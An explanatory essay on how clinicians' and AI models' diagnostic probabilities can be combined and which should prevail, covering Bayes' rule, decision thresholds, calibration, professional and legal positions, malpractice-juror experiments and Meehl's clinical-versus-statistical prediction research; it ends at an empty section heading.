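# Clinicians and AI in diagnosis: combining their probability estimates and deciding which should prevail

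## Diagnostic probabilities and four ways to share a decision

Medical diagnosis, which means working out which disease, if any, explains a patient's symptoms and test results, seldom ends in certainty. Doctors usually order a scan or prescribe an antibiotic because some disease has become probable enough to act on. For most of the history of medicine, that probability was the doctor's own estimate, often not expressed as a number. AI models now estimate these probabilities too. Some are short statistical formulas that use a patient's age and blood results; others are neural networks that analyse X-rays, or large language models that work from a written case history. A clinician (anyone who makes or contributes to a diagnosis, such as a physician, radiologist or nurse) may think a disease is likely when the model's estimate is a few per cent. Somebody has to decide how to combine the two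 estimates, and which should prevail when they would lead to different treatments.

### From evidence to a probability

The pre-test probability is the probability of disease estimated before a given piece of evidence comes in. If the clinician knows nothing about the patient, the best estimate is the prevalence, meaning the share of the population with the disease. Age, symptoms and history raise or lower this estimate, and the probability after one piece of evidence becomes the pre-test probability for the next.

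A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Patients want to know how likely they are to have the disease given their result, which is a different probability. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the difference with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). About 86 per cent of men with prostate cancer test positive, but this does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer.

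Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. Give the test to 1,000 people. One has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 who don't have it, 5 per cent, or about 50, test positive as well. That makes 51 positive results, of which one is real, so a positive result means about a 2 per cent chance of disease. (Clinicians get problems of this type right only about one time in ten when the figures come as conditional probabilities, according to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*.)

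Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any test, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable that finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a positive test it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Then:

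post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

In the example the likelihood ratio is 1.00 / 0.05 = 20 and the pre-test odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them gives post-test odds of 20 to 999, which is again a probability of about 2 per cent.

Writing the rule this way separates what depends on the test from what depends on the patient. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives figures for a common prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities, whose prevalence rises from about 1 in 1,000 at a maternal age of 20 to 1 in 38 at 42. Because the pre-test odds differ, a positive result on the same test means a 2 per cent chance of an abnormality in young mothers and 34 per cent in a high-risk group.

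An AI model's output changes the probability of disease by the same arithmetic as any other evidence. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives the example of a model that screens heart tracings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with a sensitivity of 79 per cent and a specificity of 79.5 per cent. Of 1,000 fifty-year-olds, 5 have the condition. The model flags 4 of them, along with 204 people who don't have it, so only about 2 in every 100 people it flags have the condition.

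### The decision threshold

A probability doesn't yet settle what to do. For that one needs to know how bad the possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability of disease. Acting on a patient who turns out to be healthy has a cost, C_FP (for false positive), and failing to act on a patient who turns out to be ill has a cost, C_FN (for false negative). "Cost" here covers pain, lost years of life, money, whatever the decision-maker cares about, and correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and not acting costs *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when the second amount is larger, which rearranges to:

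*p* / (1 − *p*) > C_FP / C_FN

A clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false positive (C_FP) divided by the cost of a false negative (C_FN), or equivalently when the probability of disease exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to model the choices of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's older version of the probability threshold, 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula, with H as C_FP and B as C_FN.

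The threshold varies greatly between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. There can also be two thresholds for one patient. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model, published by Pauker and a colleague in 1980, in which the clinician does nothing below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and orders more tests in between.

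The threshold varies between people too. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, discuss men with a raised PSA who must choose whether to have a prostate biopsy, which is painful and carries a risk of sepsis. A threshold of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, so a man who adopts it regards a missed high-grade cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A man who would accept a biopsy only at 20 per cent regards it as four times worse, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* points out. The first man might have children at school and want any lethal cancer found early. If both men have a risk of 15 per cent, the first should have the biopsy and the second should decline it. Neither is wrong, and improving the model would not resolve their difference, because they already agree on the probability and disagree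 only about how to weigh the harms.

In another example, Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side-effect, such as a stroke, in 1 per cent of those who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10 per cent, because a tenth of 10 per cent is 1 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds harm from the treatment relative to harm from the disease. Someone who dreads a stroke twice as much as a heart attack has a threshold of 20 per cent.

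Deciding whether the clinician or the AI should prevail therefore involves two questions. The first is whose probability is closer to the truth, and the model's may well be. The second is whose view of how bad each kind of error is should set the threshold for acting, and accuracy has no bearing on that. A model that outputs only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" has someone's threshold built into it, which the patient may not share.

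### Calibration, discrimination, trust and reliance

"Accurate" also has two meanings when it describes probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients with the disease above patients without it. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often patients have the disease. If they match well, about 20 in 100 patients given a probability of 20 per cent have it.

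Suppose ten of 100 patients have cancer, and a model outputs 9 per cent for each of those ten and 1 per cent for each of the other ninety. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong, since everyone at 9 per cent has cancer. If the clinic biopsies patients at 10 per cent and above, it biopsies nobody and misses all ten cancers. A model can also fail in the opposite way. If it outputs 10 per cent for all 100 patients, it is calibrated on average but doesn't help the clinic choose whom to biopsy.

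Milder versions occur in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on data from 2 million British patients. Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the customary 20 per cent threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, almost twice as many as QRISK2, which would have selected 110. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* found a similar pattern in five models for deep vein thrombosis. Their AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one overestimated risk over part of the range and another underestimated it. A threshold is an absolute probability, so a high AUC alone does not justify letting a model's figure decide a case, particularly as a model can lose its calibration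 when it moves to a hospital with different patients. Clinicians' estimates can also rank patients poorly or be badly calibrated.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that the model will help people reach their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's output. It is appropriate when clinicians follow the model where it is right and keep their own judgement where it is wrong.

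### One X-ray and four arrangements

A man of 60 has a chest X-ray that shows an opacity, a pale patch where the lung should look dark. According to Agarwal and colleagues, such a patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely, and a persistent cough would support that explanation, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more probable. The radiologist knows from the referral that this man has no cough, but the model receives only the image. Information about the patient that the clinician has and the model did not receive is called contextual information.

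Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 10 per cent from the referral alone and at 25 per cent after looking at the image. The model's output is 8 per cent. The next step would be a CT scan, and the threshold for ordering one is 10 per cent, so her second estimate would justify a scan but the model's would not.

*The clinician decides, using the model's estimate as advice.* The radiologist sees the model's 8 per cent and decides how much weight to give it. She may lower her own estimate to 18 per cent and still order the scan, or lower it to 9 and send the man home. Most systems in use work roughly like this; Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the US regulator has approved typically support a clinician rather than operate autonomously. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic where a model sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal.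 Radiologists still report every film, but doctors can send a "normal" one for early review if they are unsure of it, or act on an "abnormal" one before the radiologist has reported.

*The model decides alone.* Eight per cent is below the threshold, so there is no scan, and nobody weighs the missing cough. Actual proposals are narrower. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers letting a model report only the films it classifies as normal. A product from Oxipit holds the first European CE mark for doing so, though British rules still require a human to sign every report. The paper's example of the danger is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though his X-ray is normal, so the decision could be wrong even if the model read the image perfectly.

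*Each case goes to whichever decides it better.* A rule assigns each case according to the model's output. A film at 0.2 per cent might be left entirely to the model, while this man's film, at 8 per cent and so near the threshold, goes to the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues allow a case to go to the model, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the model's output. Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the physician Eric Topol have argued for a similar "case allocation" scheme, alongside two others in which the model and the radiologist handle successive stages of the work. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports their proposal. Autonomous reporting of normal films is in effect a division of this sort, and the model's share could be large. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and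 prospects* reports an average share of 42.3 per cent of films across published studies, with an average sensitivity of 97.8 per cent.

*The clinician supplies a probability and a formula combines it with the model's.* The formula's result then decides what happens. If 4 per cent of the patients in the model's training data had cancer, an output of 8 per cent roughly doubles the odds, so the model's reading of the image has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Applying that ratio to the radiologist's 10 per cent from the referral raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18 per cent, and the man gets his scan. The calculation goes wrong, however, if she supplies the 25 per cent she reached after studying the image herself. Doubling those odds gives 40 per cent, and much of the rise comes from counting the same pale patch twice. This is the problem of overlap, the part of the evidence that clinician and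 model share. Agarwal and colleagues also worry that people who know a formula will process their answer may report strategically, as a radiologist could by saying 50 per cent because she wants the scan.

### The facts on which the choice turns

Which of the four ways is best over thousands of patients depends on things researchers can measure, whereas an invented example with one patient can make any of them look best. Letting the model decide alone requires that its probabilities be well calibrated and discriminating for the patients at hand, and that clinicians have little useful information that it lacks. Combining the estimates with a formula requires that clinicians' probabilities be informative and that someone has estimated how much their information overlaps with the model's. Dividing the cases requires a way to predict whether the clinician or the model will do better on each one,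 and the model's confidence is the obvious candidate. The clinician's time also matters. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) compares the model alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist aided by the model on 324 chest X-rays, and applies a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part.

The adviser arrangement depends the most on how clinicians behave. They have to move towards the model's figure by about the right amount, without automation bias (giving it more weight than it deserves) or automation neglect (giving it less), and notice when it is wrong. Asking clinicians whether they trust the model won't show whether they do this. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported greater trust or willingness to use a system, and 11 reported a favourable change in what clinicians did.

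*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses several of these quantities to derive a rule for when to withhold the model's output, show it, or automate the decision. The output is withheld when the model is too weak and shown in a middle band where it complements the human, and the decision is automated once the model is strong enough. The limits of that band depend on the model's accuracy, its overlap with the human, and how people respond to it. A clinician who applied Bayes' rule correctly could never expect to do worse by seeing one more piece of evidence, since at worst she would give it no weight. So apart from saving time, the case for hiding a model's estimate from clinicians, or for taking the decision out of their hands once they have seen it, rests on how far they fall short of that ideal.

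## The view that the clinician should have the final word

The main professional bodies of American doctors hold that physicians should make the decisions, with AI models advising them. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) accepts that AI can identify patterns and support decisions, but leaves physicians responsible for "balancing competing risks" and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. According to the AMA, its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the delegates also want any tool that diagnoses or prescribes autonomously to be "used at the direction of the treating physician".

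The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal medicine, takes much the same position. Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, write on its behalf that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making, and that physicians should be able to overrule a model's defaults. They also concede that models may outperform clinicians in some instances, so the ACP cannot justify putting physicians in charge by claiming that they are always more accurate. The ACP published a second paper in 2026. According to epocrates' summary, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college now accepts some autonomous AI, provided that it is rare, is confined to simple, low-stakes decisions, and always leaves a way to bring in a clinician.

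In October 2026 the AMA released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* quotes the framework's central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under that principle, a model could eventually earn the authority to settle some questions itself, though under the June policy it would still work at a physician's direction.

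### What the reasons justify

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that physicians should oversee a patient's care, but they don't agree on what "oversight" means, as the Digital Medicine Society, the AMA's partner in the August framework, acknowledges. It could mean a veto, where the model's decision takes effect unless a clinician steps in, or a required sign-off, where nothing happens until she approves. Or she might only set the threshold with the patient, while the probability comes from elsewhere, perhaps from the model alone. People who want the clinician to have the final word usually appeal to her knowledge of the patient, the patient's values, accountability and the need to catch errors, but these reasons don't all support giving her the same power.

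One argument for giving clinicians the final word is their knowledge of the patient. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit, writes that more than once she acted because something seemed wrong, even though the coma score, the imaging and the other data all showed the patient to be unchanged. Each time, she writes, deferring to the data would have led to a different outcome. But people tend to remember cases like these, and she doesn't say how often the feeling was mistaken.

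Contextual information can justify a veto, but only when there is enough of it. Bayes' rule gives the amount. If what the clinician knows is independent of what the model saw, it can carry a patient over the threshold when

likelihood ratio of her information ≥ threshold odds / model's odds

For the man with the opacity on his X-ray, the threshold of 10 per cent is odds of 0.111 and the model's 8 per cent is odds of 0.087, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 is enough to reach the threshold. The referral, with its missing cough, moved the radiologist from the 4 per cent typical of the model's training data to 10 per cent. That is a ratio of 2.7, so she is right to order the CT scan. If the model had put his risk at 0.5 per cent, she would have needed a ratio of about 22, far more than the referral provided. The argument also weakens as hospitals give models more of the record, because a model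 given the referral letter can use that information too.

A patient's values affect only the threshold. The ACP argues in a 2026 paper that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time (reported in Psychiatric Times, *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice*, 2026). Even if that is true, it justifies only a right to set the threshold, and that right belongs to the patient. The clinician's role is to explain the harms and find out how the patient weighs them. Radiologists often read X-rays of patients they have never met, so requiring a radiologist's signature doesn't bring those patients' values into the decision. The doctor who ordered the X-ray is better placed to do that.

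Accountability is the best argument for requiring a doctor to sign off. A patient harmed by a wrong decision can ask the doctor to explain it, complain to the licensing board, or sue. The ACP points out that an AI cannot be accountable to patients in this way. If a doctor has signed every decision, the patient always has someone to hold accountable.

But there are other ways to hold someone accountable. A head of radiology could answer for the rule that lets a model report normal films, much as he answers for the choice of a scanner. The AMA's own October framework, as Kallur describes it, would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a radiologist who has to sign reports faster than she can read the films should bear little accountability, because signing gives her hardly any control.

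The remaining argument for giving clinicians the final word is that they can catch the model's errors, but their review helps only if they correct more errors than they add by overruling the model when it is right. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 cases right, and a radiologist corrects 2 of its 5 errors but overrules 3 of its correct results. If all errors are equally bad, her review has made things worse, because there are now 6 errors instead of 5. A more accurate model makes it harder for her to help. If it is right in 99 of 100 cases, overruling one correct result cancels the benefit of catching its only error.

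In the ACP's own paper, Daneshvar and colleagues write that experts are just as likely as beginners to rely too much on automated systems, and that training mostly doesn't change this. They add that too much scepticism also harms patients, who then miss whatever benefit the model offers. The ACP now treats deskilling, the loss of skill in people who rely on a machine, as an ethical problem, because a doctor who has lost the skill can no longer spot the machine's errors. In the survey described in the AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 88 per cent of physicians were concerned about losing skills. So the hope of catching errors supports a sign-off only for tasks on which reviewers do better than break even. For other tasks it supports a cheaper check, such as having radiologists review a sample of the model's reports afterwards.

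### Laws that put a person in charge

US device law gives software makers a reason to leave the decision to a doctor. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Software now falls outside device regulation if it lets a physician independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article by an emergency physician who works for a company that sells medical AI. The standard example is a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs the prescription.

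The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which does not extend it to software that analyses medical images. A model that reads chest X-rays is therefore still a device and needs the agency's clearance. The distinction makes some sense. A doctor who sees a warning about two named drugs can look up the interaction. A radiologist who sees "8 per cent" from a neural network can disagree with the figure but can't check it, because looking at the film again gives her only a second reading of her own and doesn't show her how the model arrived at its answer.

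The exemption depends on the physician being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it neither requires her to do so nor gives her a veto. The Digital Medicine Society points out that the FDA regulates products and has no authority over the practice of medicine. The agency may be moving towards a different test. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as examiners assess physicians, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

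Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. For a diagnostic model, this gives the overseer a veto but does not require anyone to approve each result. It is doubtful that awareness helps much, given what the ACP writes about training. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

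American states have required a human decision most clearly in insurance. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes a Texas law, SB 815, under which only a qualified human reviewer can decide for an insurer that care is not medically necessary. Chief Healthcare Executive reports that California also requires doctors to review decisions made by insurers' AI tools. Both laws cover payment for care, not diagnosis. But the Texas law requires a person only for refusals, and a hospital could adopt a similar rule by letting a model order further tests by itself and requiring a doctor's signature before it rules out a disease.

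US states are taking different approaches to AI in diagnosis and treatment. Legislators in New York have introduced a bill that likens clinical AI to a person practising medicine without a licence, and California requires clinicians to tell patients when AI is involved, according to the Los Angeles Times piece. Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing by AI.

Professional discipline covers some of what these statutes leave out. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American doctors, issued guidance that holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Under the guidance, how closely boards scrutinise a tool should depend on the context, and they should look most closely at tools that most resemble the practice of medicine. A physician who uses such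 a tool is therefore responsible for its output whether or not a statute lets her overrule it.

### What jurors make of a doctor who disagrees

Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported that doctors who reject a model's finding run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. The main figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention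 AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used a model, which had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the model was wrong.

In the brain case, a little over 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50 per cent when the model had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when the model had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the model.

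The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment measures how harshly people judge someone who overrules a correct model. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm harms nobody and has little reason to fear a lawsuit, but she can't know beforehand whether the alarm is false. According to the figures, missing a bleed that the model also missed leaves her no worse off than if she had worked alone, while dismissing one that the model flagged is much harder to defend. She therefore has an incentive to agree with the model when it flags a bleed.

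Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order follow-up scans to protect themselves. If a patient considers a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold formula puts his threshold for scanning at 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. But if the model has flagged something and the radiologist, fearing a lawsuit, counts a missed cancer as 19 times as bad, her threshold is 5 per cent. If she puts his risk at 7 per cent, he will get a scan that he should decline by his own weighing of the harms. Fear of a lawsuit therefore weakens one of the reasons for giving her the final word, since she no longer applies the patient's threshold.

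The percentages may not carry over to real trials, because the participants judged short hypothetical cases, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and deliberates. There are few precedents for how courts will treat such disagreements. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than any single figure, because the versions differed only in what participants learned about the AI.

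### Whether the final word is only nominal

These results support an objection to the whole view. If a doctor takes a legal risk whenever she overrules the model, she may formally have the final word but follow the model in practice, and then take the blame for decisions she hardly made. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin made a similar point in a 2025 brief on AI that assists physicians. In a passage that Bettelheim quotes, they wrote that because people see the human operator as being in control, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They found that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than the vendor, the health system or the regulator. Medical Economics reports that the brief also warned of emotional strain on clinicians.

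The UK's Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, has the same complaint. It warned in June 2026 that UK law allows courts to hold a doctor fully liable for harm that began with an AI's mistake, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026). Its examples include a model that overlooks a lung tumour and one that wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The society wants the government to class AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers would bear part of the liability. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US in 2025 would instead leave liability with the doctors and other professionals who use AI, and would protect developers that disclose how their systems work, The Independent reported.

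The objection about incentives applies mainly when the doctor wants to do less than the model suggests, and it is then that her final word is in doubt. Liability discourages her from dismissing a model's alarm, but it does much less to stop her acting on a suspicion that the model's estimate doesn't support. A radiologist who sees 8 per cent on the screen and orders the CT scan anyway risks an unnecessary scan, but nothing in Bernstein's results suggests that jurors would punish her for it.

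A defender of the view can also answer that having the final word has never protected doctors from consequences. They have always been free to disregard a laboratory result, but had to justify doing so if the patient came to harm. If a model is usually right, a doctor ought to hesitate before overruling it. The penalty for overruling it becomes unfair when jurors overestimate the model, and Bernstein suspects that many do, because they think of AI as something like magic. When the model had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also reduced findings against radiologists who had disagreed with the model.

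The order in which the radiologist works also affects whether people side with an injured patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group had 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The model correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the model's result already in view, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. When she read it first without the model and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did.

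In both versions, the radiologist overruled the same correct warning, with the same result for the patient. The double reading seems to have persuaded participants that she had used her own judgement. A single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, although that explanation fits poorly with her having just rejected the machine's finding. The 52.9 per cent for the double reading is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the procedure may remove most of the penalty. However, it makes every scan take longer to read, and much of the appeal of these models is the time they are supposed to save.

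Clear rules on liability came first among the regulatory measures that physicians wanted in the AMA's 2026 survey. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's delegates voted on 9 November to seek laws protecting doctors from liability for choosing not to use an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. The delegates also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

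Read broadly, that protection would give clinicians a real final word but weaken accountability. In Bernstein's brain case, the law would protect the radiologist because she declined to follow a recommendation. The vendor's product found the bleed, so it was not defective. The patient would have irreversible brain damage and might have nobody to sue, even though a main reason for giving a doctor the final word was that someone should be answerable. A narrower law could avoid this by requiring that jurors be told that disagreeing with a model is not in itself evidence of negligence. The patient could still win by showing that a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. When the case was described without AI, more than half of the participants thought he should win.

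## The view that the model should decide alone

The case for taking the decision away from the doctor is older than AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making forecasts about people: clinical prediction, in which a professional considers the facts and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula or table converts the facts into a forecast that is the same whoever applies the method. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a psychiatric patient would recover. The clinicians were not clearly better in any of them.

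A 1941 study compared psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to shock therapy with predictions from a scale that added up 30 ratings of each patient. The scale was right far more often. If anything, the psychiatrists had an advantage, because staff decided at a meeting afterwards how well each patient had done. Many of the ratings were impressions that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, so the staff seem to have noticed the right things about their patients but combined them badly.

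Meehl reviewed the subject again in Science in 1989, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. By then there were nearly 100 comparisons, and the formula had equalled or beaten the clinician in virtually all of them. In one of their examples, Lewis Goldberg had asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. The clinicians were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 per cent. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time.

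William Grove and his colleagues published the fullest count in 2000, a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly more accurate in about 64 of them, the two were roughly level in about as many, and the clinician was clearly more accurate in 8. The mean effect size was about 0.12, or roughly 10 per cent greater accuracy for the formula. Clinicians therefore won about 6 per cent of the comparisons, slightly more than the maximum of 5 per cent that Meehl gave in his 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula's advantage is smaller than the literature's reputation might suggest, but even a formula that only ties with a psychiatrist is worth using because it saves the psychiatrist's time.

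Grove and Meehl attribute the 8 exceptions partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having had more data than the formula. The second explanation seems to support the argument from contextual information. But the meta-analysis found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, where one would expect them to notice what a formula misses.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it imitates

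Goldberg then built a formula for each of his 29 clinicians. He fitted each formula only to that clinician's answers, not to the correct diagnoses, so it could not contain any knowledge about psychosis that the clinician lacked. Even so, the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

The reason is that people are inconsistent. Shown the same scores on a Monday and a Friday, a clinician may give two different answers. Write her judgement as J = S + E, where S is the part that follows from her usual way of weighing the findings and E is everything else, such as tiredness or the memory of her last patient. If E has nothing to do with the disease, then:

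correlation of J with the truth = correlation of S with the truth × (standard deviation of S / standard deviation of J)

If E accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in her judgements, the ratio of the standard deviation of S to that of her judgements is √0.64, or 0.8. If S, her usual way of weighing the findings, has a correlation of 0.50 with the truth, her actual judgements have a correlation of only 0.40. A formula that copies S and leaves out E would have a correlation of 0.50.

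E may also contain real insight that the formula loses by leaving E out, for instance if she noticed a combination of scores that a simple sum can't represent. Goldberg's results suggest that the noise usually outweighs the insight. Hillel Einhorn found an extreme case in 1972, when he asked pathologists to rate nine features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then to rate overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the features did predict survival.

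The formula can work well even with poorly chosen weights. Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that a formula which gives every predictor the same weight still beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical data. If one of two unrelated findings matters twice as much as the other, a score that weights them equally still has a correlation of 3 / √10, or about 0.95, with the ideal score. Choosing the right findings and knowing in which direction each one points matters more than the exact weights, and experts are good at both. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept its answer.

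Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the evaluation considers only average performance. Parole, the opening example in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), fits well because a prisoner either reoffends or doesn't and his convictions are on file. Much of medicine used to fail the data requirement, because someone had to turn an X-ray or a patient's description of his pain into numbers before putting it into a formula. Neural networks and language models have removed much of that obstacle. The requirement about averages remains, and it matters most to a patient who differs from the average in a way the model's inputs don't capture.

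### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which someone should overrule the formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would disregard the equation.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A probability of 90 per cent is odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is a thousand times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of just under 1 per cent. The broken leg is close to decisive and anyone can check it, but it is too rare for the equation to have included it.

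For the man with the opacity on his chest X-ray, the equivalent of the broken leg would be an X-ray taken at another hospital ten years earlier in which the opacity looks the same. His lack of a cough is not equivalent, since it justifies a CT scan only because the model's estimate was already close to the threshold.

People who are free to override a formula do so too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl cited a 1984 study of progressive brain dysfunction, in which a formula based on intelligence tests was right in 83 per cent of new cases. Working from the same test results, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63 per cent and experienced ones in 58 per cent. When the researchers also showed them the formula's answer, the two groups improved to 68 and 75 per cent respectively, but both would have done better by always following the formula.

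Clinicians can easily make too many exceptions because every patient is unusual in some way, and a clinician who overrides the model seldom finds out what would have happened had she followed it. This is a reason to restrict exceptions, but not necessarily to abolish them. A hospital could let the model decide unless the clinician can name a checkable fact that the model did not have, such as the old X-ray. A feeling that the patch looks harmless would not be enough.

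### The argument that correction makes care worse

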